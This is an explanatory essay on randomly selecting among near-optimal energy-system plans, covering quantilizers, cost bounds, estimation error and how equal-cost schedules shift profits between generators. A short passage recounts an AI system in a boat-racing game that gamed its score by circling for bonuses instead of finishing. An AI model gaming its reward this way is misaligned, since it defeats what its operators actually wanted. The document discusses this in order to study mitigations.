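# Objections to choosing at random among near-optimal plans

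## What it means to choose at random among near-optimal plans

Choosing at random among near-optimal plans is a selection rule for planning problems in which many different plans score almost equally well. The planner sets a margin around the best score, keeps the plans inside it and picks one by a lottery with stated odds. Suppose a planner must decide which power stations and energy stores Europe should build. Her model has produced 263 investment plans, all within 5% of the lowest cost, but only one can go ahead. One plan has no batteries at all, and another has more than 2,300 gigawatt-hours of them.

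The figures come from *G-ORACLE* (Hajikazemi and Steinke, 2026), which explored a simplified model of the European electricity system with one node for each of 34 countries. It started with 17 plans and added one in each of 246 rounds. Within 5% of the lowest cost, capacity could range from 184 to 1,290 gigawatts for fixed solar panels, from 236 to 535 for onshore wind, and from 220 to 366 for gas turbines. The 263 plans only outline the set of possible plans. Because the model is linear, any blend of two plans within the 5% limit is also a plan within that limit, so the full set is infinite.

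### The near-optimal set

Write c·x for the cost of a plan x, and v* for the lowest cost found. The near-optimal set with slack ε is

{ x : x is feasible and c·x ≤ (1 + ε) v* }

A feasible plan meets every constraint in the model, such as serving demand in each hour of the year. If the cheapest plan costs €100 billion and ε, the allowed increase in cost, is 5%, the near-optimal set contains every feasible plan that costs €105 billion or less. If ε is 0, the set contains only the plans tied for cheapest.

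In energy planning these sets are large because cost is flat near its minimum, so a planner can swap a good deal of wind for solar, or storage for transmission, with little change in the total. *Near-optimal energy planning strategies with modeling to generate alternatives* (Lombardi, van Greevenbroek and colleagues, 2025) compares six studies of European and American systems. With a slack of only 2%, wind capacity could shift by as much as 47%, and solar by as much as 68%, of the total renewable capacity in the least-cost plan. *An Optimal Solution is Not Enough* (Viens, Skolfield and colleagues, 2025) notes that if two parts of a network each have several equally good layouts, every combination of them is a candidate for the whole. Ten regions with two equally cheap options each give 1,024 plans.

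### Ways of ending up with one plan

A uniform draw within the slack gives every near-optimal plan the same chance of being chosen, which is 1/n for a finite list of n plans.

A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, a set of probabilities over plans fixed before anyone looks at the scores. It keeps the best-scoring fraction q of that distribution and draws a plan at random from that fraction, leaving the plans' relative probabilities unchanged. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the rule for AI systems whose operators cannot write down everything they care about. MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper*, suggests a base distribution that weights each action by how likely a person would be to take it. For a grid, the weights might reflect how often experienced engineers would propose each plan.

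A deterministic tie-break is a rule fixed in advance that always returns the same plan for the same inputs. For example, it might choose the plan with the lowest cost, then the shortest length of new power line, then the lowest plan number. Lee, Roy and colleagues (2026) use a simple version in *Autonomous agents for electricity-system planning*. Language-model agents propose grid designs, standard engineering software simulates and checks them, and the system keeps the cheapest design that passes. Different searches can produce different candidates, but choosing from a given list involves no chance. The candidates' costs are often very close. For the New York system in 2023, four searches ended with plans that differed by at most $48,000 a year on a total of about $8.03 billion.

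Many organizations don't deliberately use any of these rules. They take whatever plan the solver returns first. Viens and colleagues give the example of a three-node network in which either of two generators could serve the whole load at the same cost. Their solver assigned all 100 units of output to Generator 1 and none to Generator 2. If the generators belonged to different companies, one company would sell nothing, without any person having decided that. The result depends on the solver's internal method and sometimes on details as trivial as the order in which someone typed in the data, so this default can look like a lottery from outside, but it has no stated odds. Anyone who objects to a random draw should compare it with this default as well as with a well-documented rule.

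### "The top tenth" and "within 5%" are different sets

A quantilizer differs from a random draw from the near-optimal set, though people sometimes describe it as one. An invented example with five plans shows the difference. Each plan's base probability is how often engineers would propose it.

| Plan | Cost | Base probability | Uniform draw, ε = 5% | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | Quantilizer, q = 0.04 | Lowest cost |
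|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1 |
| B | 103 | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0 |
| C | 104 | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 109 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 120 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Plan D costs 9% more than plan A, so a 5% slack rules it out. The quantilizer with q = 0.1 still picks it one time in five, because plans A, B and C together hold only 8% of the base probability and D supplies the other 2% needed to fill the top 10%. With q = 0.04, the quantilizer never picks plan C, even though C is well within the slack.

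So ε caps the money a draw can cost, while q caps how far the draw can depart from the base distribution. Neither cap implies the other. In the table, the uniform draw raises plan A's chance from 2% to 33%, a factor of almost 17. If engineers proposed plan A only once in 10,000 cases, the factor would be over 3,000, and the rule would not prevent it. The best-known safety argument for random choice relies on limiting this factor.

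### The quantilizer and its bound

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives a definition that also covers the awkward plan at the cut-off. Let γ(a) be the base probability of plan a, and let q be a number above 0 and at most 1. Rank the plans from best score to worst, ordering equal scores arbitrarily. Go down the list, adding up base probabilities, and call the plan at which the total first reaches q the boundary plan, b. The quantilizer then picks plan a with probability Q(a), where

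- Q(a) = γ(a)/q if a ranks above b;
- Q(b) = 1 − (the sum of γ(a)/q over all plans above b);
- Q(a) = 0 if a ranks below b.

With q = 1, this is the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it becomes ordinary optimization over the plans with nonzero base probability.

No plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. Plans above b become exactly 1/q times as likely, and plans below b get probability zero. Plan b gets the remaining probability, Q(b), which is 1 minus the total that Q assigns to the plans above b. Because the base probabilities of b and the plans above it add up to at least q, Q(b) is at most γ(b)/q.

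Now let h(a) ≥ 0 be a harm that plan a would cause and that the score does not include, and let k be its expected value under the base distribution. Since Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every plan,

E_Q[h] = Σ Q(a) h(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a) h(a) = k/q.

Suppose one in a thousand of the plans engineers would propose leads to a serious failure. If we count each failure as a harm of 1, the expected harm of a plan drawn at random from these proposals is k = 0.001. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 then has an expected harm of at most 0.01, or one chance in a hundred of a serious failure. It reaches that limit when all the dangerous plans are among the cheapest tenth. An optimizer in the same situation may pick a dangerous plan every time.

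The result depends heavily on k. If engineers' own proposals failed one time in five, the same formula would give a bound of 2, which is useless because the harm cannot exceed 1. The guarantee also depends on the condition h ≥ 0, which means that no plan is better than its score. Carey extends it to cases where a plan may be better than its score by up to some amount c, but the guaranteed performance then falls by a further c(1 − q)/q, or 9c when q = 0.1. If hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only drawing from the base distribution unchanged (q = 1) keeps a guarantee.

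### Why people propose a draw

The main reason to choose at random among near-optimal plans is distrust of the score. A planner optimizes a proxy objective, usually cost, that stands in for a longer list of things people want. Hard optimization tends to find plans for which the two diverge. Carey recalls an AI system that, trained to score points in a boat-racing game, circled one spot collecting the same bonus and never finished the race. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of agents that are part of the world they act in, illustrates the appeal of a random choice with apples. If one apple in a large heap is rotten, a random pick is very likely safe, whereas a search for the highest-scoring apple may pick the rotten one if rot happens to raise the score. The comparison assumes that bad apples are rare, and the essay raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come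 from.

Experiments offer some support for quantilizers. Carey built three simulated tasks with a misleading score, including one that rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward when the real aim was to travel. In all three, the system trained to maximize the misleading score did badly on the real aim, and the quantilizers did better. One quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation of human play in the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. The results are much stronger evidence against optimizing hard for a bad score than for quantilizing instead of copying people.

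Formal verification does not remove the problem, because software can check a plan only against the safety requirements someone has written down. Choosing the cheapest plan that passes favours plans that save money on things no requirement protects. Lombardi and colleagues describe least-cost designs that crowd wind farms into a few of the windiest places. The people who live there may well refuse, but the model contains no rule about this.

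The system that Lee and colleagues built shows that a verified plan can be very different from what experts would have built. All 40 of its searches ended with a plan that passed the checks on the power system, the local network and annual carbon emissions. The researchers state that passing the carbon check does not establish compliance with the full policy from which they took the carbon limit. For Brazil in 2035, the accepted plans had 120 gigawatts of wind power and no batteries, while the published national plan has about 50 gigawatts of wind and 6.6 of batteries. This doesn't prove the cheaper plans wrong, since the two exercises share only some of their assumptions.

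The score also might not reveal an omission. In *Time to AC-t*, Booth, Madadkhani and colleagues (2026) planned the German and Texan grids with two common simplifications of how power flows, and then with the fuller physics of alternating current. Total costs and emissions largely agreed, but the siting of generators, the storage and the transmission lines differed substantially. A reviewer who compared only the totals would have seen little sign of these differences. In the three-node network of Viens and colleagues, the plan that puts everything on Generator 1 is optimal in the simplified model but cannot run under the fuller physics.

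Choosing at random can lower the chance of picking a plan that scores well because the objective omits a requirement, provided such plans are rare in the distribution being sampled. It does not add the missing requirement to the objective.

Two other reasons for choosing at random apply even if the scores are accurate. The first is to limit favouritism. With hundreds of plans inside the slack, a planner can pick one that suits a favoured contractor or spares a minister's constituency, and truthfully defend it as near-optimal. A lottery with odds published beforehand takes that choice away. The second is fairness. If three towns could host a substation equally well and none wants it, a lottery with equal odds gives each the same chance of being spared, and no town has to be told that it lost because of a difference of a few thousand euros in a model.

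These motives support different lotteries. A planner who distrusts the score has reason to use a quantilizer with a trustworthy base distribution. Fairness between towns requires giving each town equal odds, and giving each plan equal odds will not do this if some towns appear in more plans than others. Limiting the planner's discretion requires only that she fix the rule before she sees the plans.

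### Sampling to inform people and drawing to decide

Energy modellers already use random sampling routinely, mostly to describe the available plans rather than to choose one. In *Modeling all alternative solutions for highly renewable energy systems*, Pedersen, Victoria and colleagues (2021) mapped the near-optimal region of a European electricity model, divided it into simple geometric pieces, and drew points from each piece in proportion to its volume. This gave them 500,000 designs, compared with 100 or 500 in earlier studies. They wanted to show which technologies can replace each other, and what a slightly more expensive system could gain in equality between countries or in land use.

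Kchaou, Contino and Coppitters (2025), in *Revealing design archetypes and flexibility in e-molecule import pathways*, sampled roughly a million designs for bringing hydrogen from Morocco to Belgium, all within 10% of the lowest cost for their route, and sorted them into a few families that a decision-maker could grasp. The least-cost design was not typical. Batteries were nearly absent from the cheapest systems for three of the four fuels studied, but some near-optimal designs had up to 60 gigawatt-hours of them. A plan drawn uniformly from such a set will probably look quite unlike the cheapest one.

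In this kind of work, a person still chooses the plan. Lombardi and Pfenninger (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop MGA to generate energy system design options matching stakeholder needs*, treat the alternatives as a portfolio for stakeholders to appraise. Turan, Moret and Bardow (2025), in *ORACLE*, offer samples that are either evenly spread or as varied as possible, so that stakeholders can weigh what the model left out. Poor sampling can still mislead stakeholders by omitting good options, but they can pass over an odd design among half a million. The objections to random choice concern a different use, in which the planner builds whichever design is drawn.

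## Measuring what is lost when small differences are ignored

A planner who agrees to build whichever design the lottery picks can work out beforehand much of what she gives up. She will usually pay more than the lowest cost. She may also shift money and burdens between people in ways the total cost doesn't show, because two plans with the same cost can pay different companies and affect different places.

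### The average cost of a uniform draw

The slack ε caps the extra cost of a randomly drawn plan. In a large model, the average extra cost can be close to ε rather than half of it, because most near-optimal plans lie near the cost limit.

Take a linear model with a single cheapest plan and n free dimensions, meaning n independent ways in which a plan can change. Close to the cheapest plan, the feasible plans form a cone with that plan at its tip. If the planner doubles the excess cost t that she will accept, the cone doubles in size along each of its n dimensions, and its volume grows by a factor of 2ⁿ. The volume of plans with excess cost up to t is therefore proportional to tⁿ. For a uniform draw this gives

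P(excess ≤ t) = (t/ε)ⁿ

mean excess = ∫₀^ε t · (n tⁿ⁻¹/εⁿ) dt = nε/(n + 1)

With a slack of 5%, the formula gives these values:

| Free dimensions n | Mean excess cost | Chance that the excess is below 2.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50% | 1 in 2 |
| 3 | 3.75% | 1 in 8 |
| 10 | 4.55% | 1 in 1,024 |
| 30 | 4.84% | about 1 in a billion |

If the cheapest grid costs €100 billion and plans can vary in 30 ways, a uniform draw adds €4.84 billion on average.

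This derivation is original, not taken from the literature, and it gives the worst case only for convex near-optimal sets, which contain every blend of any two of their plans. The proof divides the set into slices, each containing the plans with the same excess cost t. By the Brunn–Minkowski theorem, a standard result in geometry, the (n − 1)th root of a slice's volume is a concave function of t. In a cone, that root rises from zero in proportion to t. In any other convex set it rises less than proportionally, so a larger share of the plans has low excess cost and the mean excess cost is smaller.

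Real models have constraints that flatten the growth in this way. Suppose a plan can differ from the cheapest one only in extra storage and extra transmission, whose costs add. With no other limits, the mean excess under a 5% slack is 3.33%. If a shortage of sites stops either item from adding more than 2.5%, every combination of the two fits within the slack, and the mean excess falls to 2.5%. Exact ties among the cheapest plans also lower the mean excess. If those plans form a region with k dimensions instead of a single point, the formula holds close to that region with n − k in place of n.

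The result does not cover models with yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to build a particular line, because their near-optimal sets aren't convex. It also does not cover a draw from a finite list, where the mean excess is the average over the list. Many methods for finding alternatives push one technology as far as the cost limit allows, so almost all the plans on a list made this way may use up the whole slack. In the earlier five-plan example, the uniform draw costs on average 2.3% more than plan A, while the quantilizer costs 3.9% more with q = 0.1, because it sometimes picks plan D, and 1.5% more with q = 0.04.

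Someone who distrusts the score can reply that these losses are only losses on the score, and that the extra money may buy protection against problems the score omits. That is fair, but it means the planner should treat the slack as an expected expense as well as a safety limit. With 30 free dimensions and ε set at 5%, she should expect to spend nearly 5% extra. If she knows what she is worried about, she could spend the same €4.84 billion deliberately, on spreading wind farms more widely or adding reserve capacity. Choosing at random makes more sense when she can't specify her worries.

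### Whether the gap is larger than the error

Defenders of choosing at random often say that small cost differences mean nothing because the model's errors are larger. If a cost estimate could easily be wrong by 8%, it seems pointless to care about a gap of 2%.

This argument compares the gap with the wrong error. Two plans for the same grid share most of their errors. If demand turns out higher than forecast, or interest rates rise, both plans become more expensive. Only the error in the difference between them can change which one is cheaper. When both estimates have standard deviation σ and their errors have correlation ρ, the difference has standard deviation

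σ_diff = σ √(2(1 − ρ))

Suppose plan A's estimated cost is 2% below plan B's, each estimate has a standard deviation of 8%, and the errors in the two estimates have a correlation of 0.98. The difference then has a standard deviation of 1.6%. If the errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, and the planner had no earlier reason to favour either plan, the probability that plan A is truly cheaper is Φ(2/1.6), or about 0.89, where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. Treating the errors as independent would have given a standard deviation of 11.3% and a probability of 0.57.

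Tossing a coin between the two plans raises cost by 1% on average, since half the time it picks the plan that is 2% more expensive. As long as 2% remains the planner's best estimate of the gap, this average doesn't depend on the size of the error. It is still 1% when the cheaper-looking plan has only a 0.57 probability of being cheaper. Noise makes it more likely that the cheaper-looking plan is really the more expensive one, but that alone doesn't give her a reason to ignore the estimate.

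To find the error in the difference between two plans, the planner should run both through the same scenarios for weather, demand, fuel prices and financing costs, and record the difference in each. Running them on different scenarios would keep their shared errors from cancelling and make the comparison look much noisier than it is.

However, near-optimal plans can differ greatly, and the correlation falls as they become less alike. A rise in gas prices, for example, will affect a plan that depends on gas differently from one that depends on batteries. With a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation of the difference is 5.1%, and with the same 2% gap, the plan estimated to be cheaper has a 0.65 probability of being so. Scenarios also can't account for a source of error that they all omit. If they all omit local opposition to wind farms, the paired comparison will give a precise estimate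 of a difference that excludes the effects of that opposition.

Noise in the cost estimates also affects which plans enter the near-optimal set. Suppose the slack is 2% and a plan truly costs 4% more than the cheapest. If the estimated difference has a standard deviation of 1.6%, the plan will appear to be within the slack about 11% of the time. The slack limits only the estimated loss, so the true loss can be larger.

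### Deciding which differences are too small to matter

Statisticians have a formal way to say that a difference is not worth pursuing. It comes from ranking and selection, the study of how to choose the best of several options when each can only be measured with noise. In their survey, Hong, Fan and Luo (2020), in *Review on Ranking and Selection*, trace the idea to Robert Bechhofer, who in 1954 introduced a parameter δ for the smallest difference in averages worth detecting. If the best two options differ by less than δ, the problem lies in the indifference zone. Otherwise it lies in what *Asymptotic Validity of the Bayes-Inspired Indifference Zone Procedure* (2015) calls the preference zone, and a procedure must meet its guarantee there. For costs, the guarantee reads

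P(select the cheapest plan) ≥ 1 − α whenever every other plan costs at least δ more

where α is the accepted chance of error.

Without δ, no procedure could promise this with a fixed amount of sampling, because the sampling required grows without limit as two plans approach a tie. If the cost difference in the paired comparison above varies by 1.6% from one scenario to the next, a planner who wants a 95% chance of identifying the plan with the lower average cost needs two scenarios when the true gap is 2%, about 700 when it is 0.1%, and about 70,000 when it is 0.01%. Even with an indifference zone, the number of simulations needed can be hard to predict. *Simulation Strategies for an Efficient Local Search to solve Stochastic Scheduling Problems* (2026) notes that such procedures guarantee a minimum probability of success but set no maximum number of simulations.

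If a planner sets an indifference zone of δ because smaller cost gaps don't matter to her, she has no cost-based objection to a lottery among plans within δ of the cheapest. But researchers in energy studies rarely choose the slack on this basis. They choose 5% or 10% to explore what else is possible. On a €100 billion grid, using 5% as δ would mean treating €5 billion as a difference not worth detecting. A planner who wants to justify a draw by indifference should set δ first, in money, and then make the slack no larger than δ.

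For a draw, she also needs a guarantee of good selection, which means finding any option within δ of the best. Hong and colleagues distinguish this from correct selection, which means finding the single best option. The guarantee above does not always ensure good selection, because it covers only cases in which the best option is clearly ahead. Hong and colleagues cite counterexamples in which a procedure meets the guarantee for correct selection but selects a good option too rarely when several options are close together.

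When the sampling budget runs out, the usual practice in this field is to choose the option with the best sample average. Researchers often judge this choice by expected opportunity cost, the average shortfall from the true best. If two plans differ by 0.1%, choosing between them by coin toss has an expected opportunity cost of 0.05%, which may well be less than the cost of running hundreds more scenarios. That is a good reason to stop studying the difference, but a weaker reason to ignore the existing estimate, which can be used without running more scenarios.

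### What the optimizer's curse says about the lowest estimate

A more serious argument for ignoring small differences is that the plan with the lowest estimated cost is likely to be one whose cost the model underestimated. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that this happens even if every estimate is unbiased. Someone who always picks the option with the best estimate and believes that estimate should expect to be disappointed on average.

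The size of the effect depends on how many options there are and how much their true values differ. Smith and Winkler (2007) found an error in their original simulation and gave revised figures in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*. The figures below are for three options whose true values are Δ apart, with independent estimation errors of standard deviation 1. The last column is the chance that a uniform draw picks the best option.

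| Separation Δ | Expected disappointment | Chance that the best estimate is the best option | Chance with a uniform draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.92 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.98 | 0.33 |

Choosing the option with the best estimate does lead to disappointment, but it is still much better than choosing at random. With Δ = 1, the three options fall short of the best by 0, 1 and 2, so a uniform draw loses 1 on average. Picking the option with the best estimate misses the best option only 27% of the time, and each miss loses 1 or 2, so the average loss is between 0.27 and 0.54. When all three options are equally good, the only harm in picking the one with the best estimate is expecting too much from it.

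In a planning model, the curse acts only on the errors that plans do not share. In the earlier example, with a standard deviation of 8% and a correlation of 0.98, the part of each error that belongs to one plan alone has a standard deviation of about 1.1%. If 30 plans have exactly the same true cost, the lowest estimate will on average be about 2.3% below the mean of the 30. The probability of 0.89 given earlier therefore applies to two plans that the planner singled out before seeing their costs, and it overstates the evidence for a plan picked because its estimate was the lowest of 30.

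Smith and Winkler propose adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods. The planner moves each estimate towards what similar plans usually cost, and moves less reliable estimates further. If all the estimates are equally reliable and she knows nothing else to separate the plans, each one moves the same fraction of the way towards that figure. The gaps shrink but the order stays the same, so the plan with the lowest original estimate remains the best choice.

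When some cost estimates are less reliable than others, adjusting for this can change how the plans rank. Suppose similar grids have cost €104 billion on average, with a standard deviation of €2 billion. Plan X relies on a new technology and has a modelled cost of €100 billion, with an error of €4 billion. Plan Y uses familiar equipment and has a modelled cost of €101 billion, with an error of €1 billion. Adjusting each estimate toward the average according to its error gives €103.2 billion for X and €101.6 billion for Y. Choosing X for its lower raw estimate would therefore be a mistake. Tossing a coin between the plans would also be worse than choosing Y, because the expected cost would be €102.4 billion.

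The curse strengthens one part of the case for a random draw. If the gaps are mostly noise, the adjusted gaps will be small, and so will the true expected loss from drawing at random. But the curse still affects a plan drawn from the near-optimal set, because plans had to have low cost estimates to enter the set. The planner still needs to correct the announced cost of whichever plan is drawn.

### Plans that cost the same but pay different people

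The losses discussed so far are differences in total cost. In wholesale electricity markets, researchers have measured the effects on individual companies when the total cost barely changes.

In many regions, an independent system operator runs the electricity grid and the wholesale market. Each day it collects offers from generators and solves a unit commitment problem to decide which hours each generating unit will run. The problem has thousands of on-or-off decisions and a tight deadline, so operators usually accept a schedule that is close to the cheapest without proving that it is the cheapest. A monopoly utility that owned every plant would lose little by this, but when plants have separate owners, the choice between two schedules with nearly equal total costs decides which owners earn money.

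In *Equity and efficiency of unit commitment in competitive electricity markets*, Johnson, Oren and Svoboda (1997) report that, in a small model of 17 units, total generator profits varied by up to 6% between equally efficient schedules because the schedules led to different energy prices. Eldridge and O'Neill (2018) reproduce the passage reporting this result in *Revisiting MIP Gaps and Pricing in RTO-scale Unit Commitment*.

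Sioshansi, O'Neill and Oren (2008), in *Economic Consequences of Alternative Solution Methods for Centralized Unit Commitment*, repeated the exercise on a much larger scale, with real offers from 276 units in New England. They first used a simplified model of one day, in which the cheapest schedule cost about $8.07 million. An older solution method, Lagrangian relaxation, gave eleven schedules that cost 0.53% to 1.82% more. Each changed the surplus of 109 to 141 units, where surplus is revenue minus the costs stated in the unit's offer. The schedule that affected the most units was neither the cheapest nor the most expensive of the eleven.

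A unit could lose money under one schedule and make money under another. One unit lost $2,387 under the cheapest schedule but gained $479 on average under the eleven alternatives. Another did not run under the cheapest schedule, but lost between $2,642 and $19,511 under the alternatives. These figures exclude the compensation that most operators pay to units that run at a loss.

The researchers then tested branch and bound, the newer method that most US operators were adopting. It finds successively better schedules and can eventually prove that one is the cheapest. On the simplified model, it found five intermediate schedules, all within 0.005% of the lowest cost. The cheapest schedule treated two units with identical offers the same way, but all five intermediate schedules treated them differently. The units' average results imply that one ran in four of the five schedules and the other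 in only one. Running meant a loss of $90.70 per megawatt-hour before compensation, so the owner of the unit that ran more often had reason to feel badly treated.

The full model of the New England market included more of the system's physical and commercial detail. The solver passed through 38 schedules before reaching the best one, and getting closer to the best did not steadily reduce how much payoffs changed. The 17th schedule was worth $13,987 less than the best, out of $10.87 million, and changed unit surpluses by $0.04 per megawatt-hour on average. The 34th was worth only $111 less than the best but changed them by $0.26. The original table for these 38 schedules labels the optimality gaps as percentages, but they are fractions, so the first schedule's gap of about 0.012 means 1.2%.

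This finding means that tightening the slack may not make a random draw harmless. A smaller ε reliably lowers the maximum loss in total cost, but it doesn't reliably limit how much the draw changes who wins and who loses, even when the remaining difference in cost is trivial.

### Payment rules that reduce the stakes

Most operators already reduce these effects with make-whole payments. If a unit's revenue for the day falls short of the costs in its offer, the operator pays the difference. A unit that barely covers its costs makes no profit whether it runs or not, so its owner has little reason to care which schedule the operator chooses.

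In the simplified New England model, make-whole payments removed almost all of the differences in unit surplus between the branch-and-bound schedules and the cheapest schedule. Sioshansi and colleagues found no difference in four of the five cases and a largest difference of $0.02 per megawatt-hour in the fifth. For the eleven older-style schedules, the payments reduced the average difference from between $5.57 and $73.66 per megawatt-hour to between $0.29 and $0.39. But the largest dollar changes for single units, which ranged from about $23,600 to $33,600, did not fall, because those units were earning unusually high profits and make-whole payments only cover losses. The results for the 38 schedules of the full model already include the payments.

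A more thorough remedy is to change how the market sets prices. Eldridge, O'Neill and Hobbs (2020), in *Near-Optimal Scheduling in Day-Ahead Markets*, illustrate this with fifteen generators. Five of them can produce either 25 megawatts or nothing, at $15 per megawatt-hour, and the operator needs only four. There are five equally cheap schedules, each leaving out a different one. Under the standard pricing rule, the price is $25, so each chosen unit makes a $250 profit and the excluded unit makes none. Switching schedules moves $250 from one owner to another, or $500 counting both the gain and the loss. Under an alternative rule, the price is $15, so none of the five owners makes a profit, whether chosen or not, and the choice of schedule no longer matters to them.

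The alternative rule calculates prices from a version of the problem in which units may run fractionally, so the prices do not depend on which schedule the operator picked. Write z for the cost of the chosen schedule, z_LB for a proven lower bound on the cheapest cost, and z_R for the cost of the fractional version. The total redistribution compared with the cheapest schedule, adding up the absolute changes for all generators and for consumers as a group, satisfies

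redistribution ≤ 2(z − z_LB) + 4(z − z_R)

The bound is useful only if the fractional version is close to the real problem. If z − z_LB is 0.1% of system cost and z − z_R is 0.28%, the redistribution can't exceed about 1.3% of system cost. If z − z_R is instead 30%, the bound is more than the total system cost. Both values of z − z_R are realistic, since they are close to the averages Eldridge and colleagues found for a tight and a loose fractional version on the smaller of their two test systems.

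The study tested four pricing rules on a standard test system with 96 generators and on data from PJM, a large US market with about 1,000 generators. The figures below show the average redistribution as a share of system cost, for schedules that cost at most 0.1% more than the cheapest.

| Pricing rule | Treatment of on-or-off decisions | 96-generator system | PJM data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted (standard) | Fixed as in the chosen schedule | 10.1% | 0.80% |
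| Partial Dispatchable | Fractional for scheduled units only | 25.1% | 0.48% |
| Loose Dispatchable | Fractional for all units, loose constraints | 2.28% | 0.02% |
| Tight Dispatchable | Fractional for all units, tight constraints | 0.12% | 0.01% |

These results show that equal-cost plans need not have unequal financial consequences. But much depends on the details of the rule, since the Partial rule made matters worse on the smaller system. In Eldridge and O'Neill's earlier study, based on PJM, a similar partial rule moved 118% of system cost in one case, while a fully fractional rule never moved more than 0.37%.

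The bound assumes that the model describes the market accurately, but operators often adjust schedules by hand. The tight rule is not claimed to be the best market design overall, because pricing also affects investment and bidding. The rule is also a remedy only for markets. If a transmission plan puts pylons beside one town instead of another, no energy price could make the two towns indifferent to the choice, and what the losing town is owed is a separate question.

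### What carries over to an explicit draw

These studies compared schedules that different solver settings or stopping points happened to produce, and none of them tested a lottery. *Near-Optimal Solutions for Day-Ahead Unit Commitment* (2024), by researchers at two US national laboratories and the University of Tennessee, calls the choice among near-optimal schedules "random" and examines its effect on generators' revenues. But that choice, like any solver default, has no stated odds and may favour the same unit repeatedly.

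The evidence about stakes also applies to random choice, because how much owners gain or lose between two schedules depends on the schedules and the payment rule, not on how the planner chooses. A planner who draws one plan at random from a set like those in New England should expect some companies to do much better and others much worse than under the cheapest plan. If she draws only once, for a power line that will stand for fifty years, later draws will not even out the gains and losses. That gives her a reason to look at who pays before she declares the plans equivalent, and perhaps to use those differences as a secondary criterion for choosing among them.

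For a choice repeated every day, an explicit draw can be much fairer than a solver. Sioshansi and Tignor (2012), in *Do Centrally Committed Electricity Markets Provide Useful Price Signals?*, simulated a year of the New England market with four settings for when the solver could stop. Even with make-whole payments, gains and losses did not necessarily cancel over the year. One generator earned $8.1 million under the cheapest schedules, $7.3 million when the solver could stop within 1% of the lowest cost, and $13.9 million when it could stop within 0.01%. One reason to expect this, according to Eldridge and O'Neill, is that the solver is deterministic, so it is likely to repeat the same transfers on days with similar conditions.

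To see how much a real lottery would change, suppose the example with five interchangeable units occurs for one hour every day for a year, under the standard price of $25. A fair draw would give each owner an 80% chance of earning $250 on a given day.

| How the operator chooses | Average yearly profit per owner | Standard deviation due to chance |
|---|---|---|
| The solver excludes the same unit every day | $0 for one owner, $91,250 for each of the others | None |
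| One draw for the whole year | $73,000 | $36,500 |
| A new draw every ten days | $73,000 | About $6,000 |
| A new draw every day | $73,000 | About $1,900 |

Daily draws almost eliminate the luck, but only if they are close to independent. Sioshansi and Tignor attribute part of the lasting difference in their results to the persistence of commitments. Starting a unit is expensive, and many units must stay on for a minimum time, so a unit that runs today is more likely to run tomorrow. Today's winner would therefore appear in more of tomorrow's near-optimal schedules, and a lottery over those schedules would be more likely to pick it again. In that case, the row for ten-day draws may be the more realistic guide.

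Gains and losses also take longer to average out when a few days matter much more than the rest. In the same simulation, one generator did worse under one set of near-optimal schedules than under the cheapest ones, and 56% of its loss for the year came on 16 September. It produced almost the same amount of electricity that day under both, but in a single hour the price was $60 per megawatt-hour under the near-optimal schedules and $502 under the cheapest. An owner whose annual income depends on a few such hours can't count on 365 draws to average out. Repeated draws also don't correct unequal odds. If one unit appears in 80% of the plans and its rival in 40%, a uniform draw over plans will give the first unit twice as many days, however long the operator keeps drawing.

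Unlike the transfers, the loss in total cost adds up day after day. On a system that costs $8.07 million a day, a draw with a slack of 0.1% can raise the cost by as much as $8,070 a day, or about $2.9 million a year. With many free dimensions, the average increase may be close to that maximum. Restricting the draw to exact ties avoids this loss. In the simplified New England model, a daily coin toss between the two units with identical offers would have added nothing to the cost of the schedule, and neither owner would have lost out four times as often as the other.

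## Testing whether the safety argument needs a random draw

A planner who distrusts the score doesn't need a random draw to avoid the top of the ranking. She might accept the draw's extra cost as protection against plans that look cheap only because the model leaves something out, but she could instead rank the plans by score and always build the one at the 99th percentile. That plan scores almost as well as the best one and avoids the most extreme optimization, and anyone can check the choice.

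### How a fixed choice changes the odds

The usual reply is that a fixed choice departs much further from the base distribution than a random draw does. If engineers would propose each of 1,000 plans equally often, each plan has a base probability of 0.001. A 0.1-quantilizer picks each of the 100 best plans with probability 0.01, ten times its base probability. A rule that always builds the tenth-best plan raises that plan's probability to 1, which is 1,000 times its base probability.

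Suppose exactly one of the 1,000 plans is harmful in a way the score doesn't show. The chance of building it depends on the rule and the plan's rank.

| Position of the harmful plan | Always the best score | Always the tenth-best | 0.1-quantilizer | Base distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere, with equal chances | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Anywhere in the top 100, with equal chances | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
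| At the very top | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Wherever the rule is most likely to pick it | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

If the harmful plan's position is unrelated to the rule, every rule has a 1 in 1,000 chance of selecting that plan, and a random draw gains nothing. If the harmful plan is certain to be in the top 100 and is equally likely to be at any of those positions, the tenth-best rule is no riskier than the quantilizer. If the harmful plan is always ranked first, the tenth-best rule is safer. The quantilizer is safer than the tenth-best rule only in the last row, where the harmful plan is whichever one the rule selects.

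That can happen if someone who knows the rule designs a plan to get the winning rank. A planner may also care about the last row because she has no idea where the harm is and wants a guarantee that holds wherever it is.

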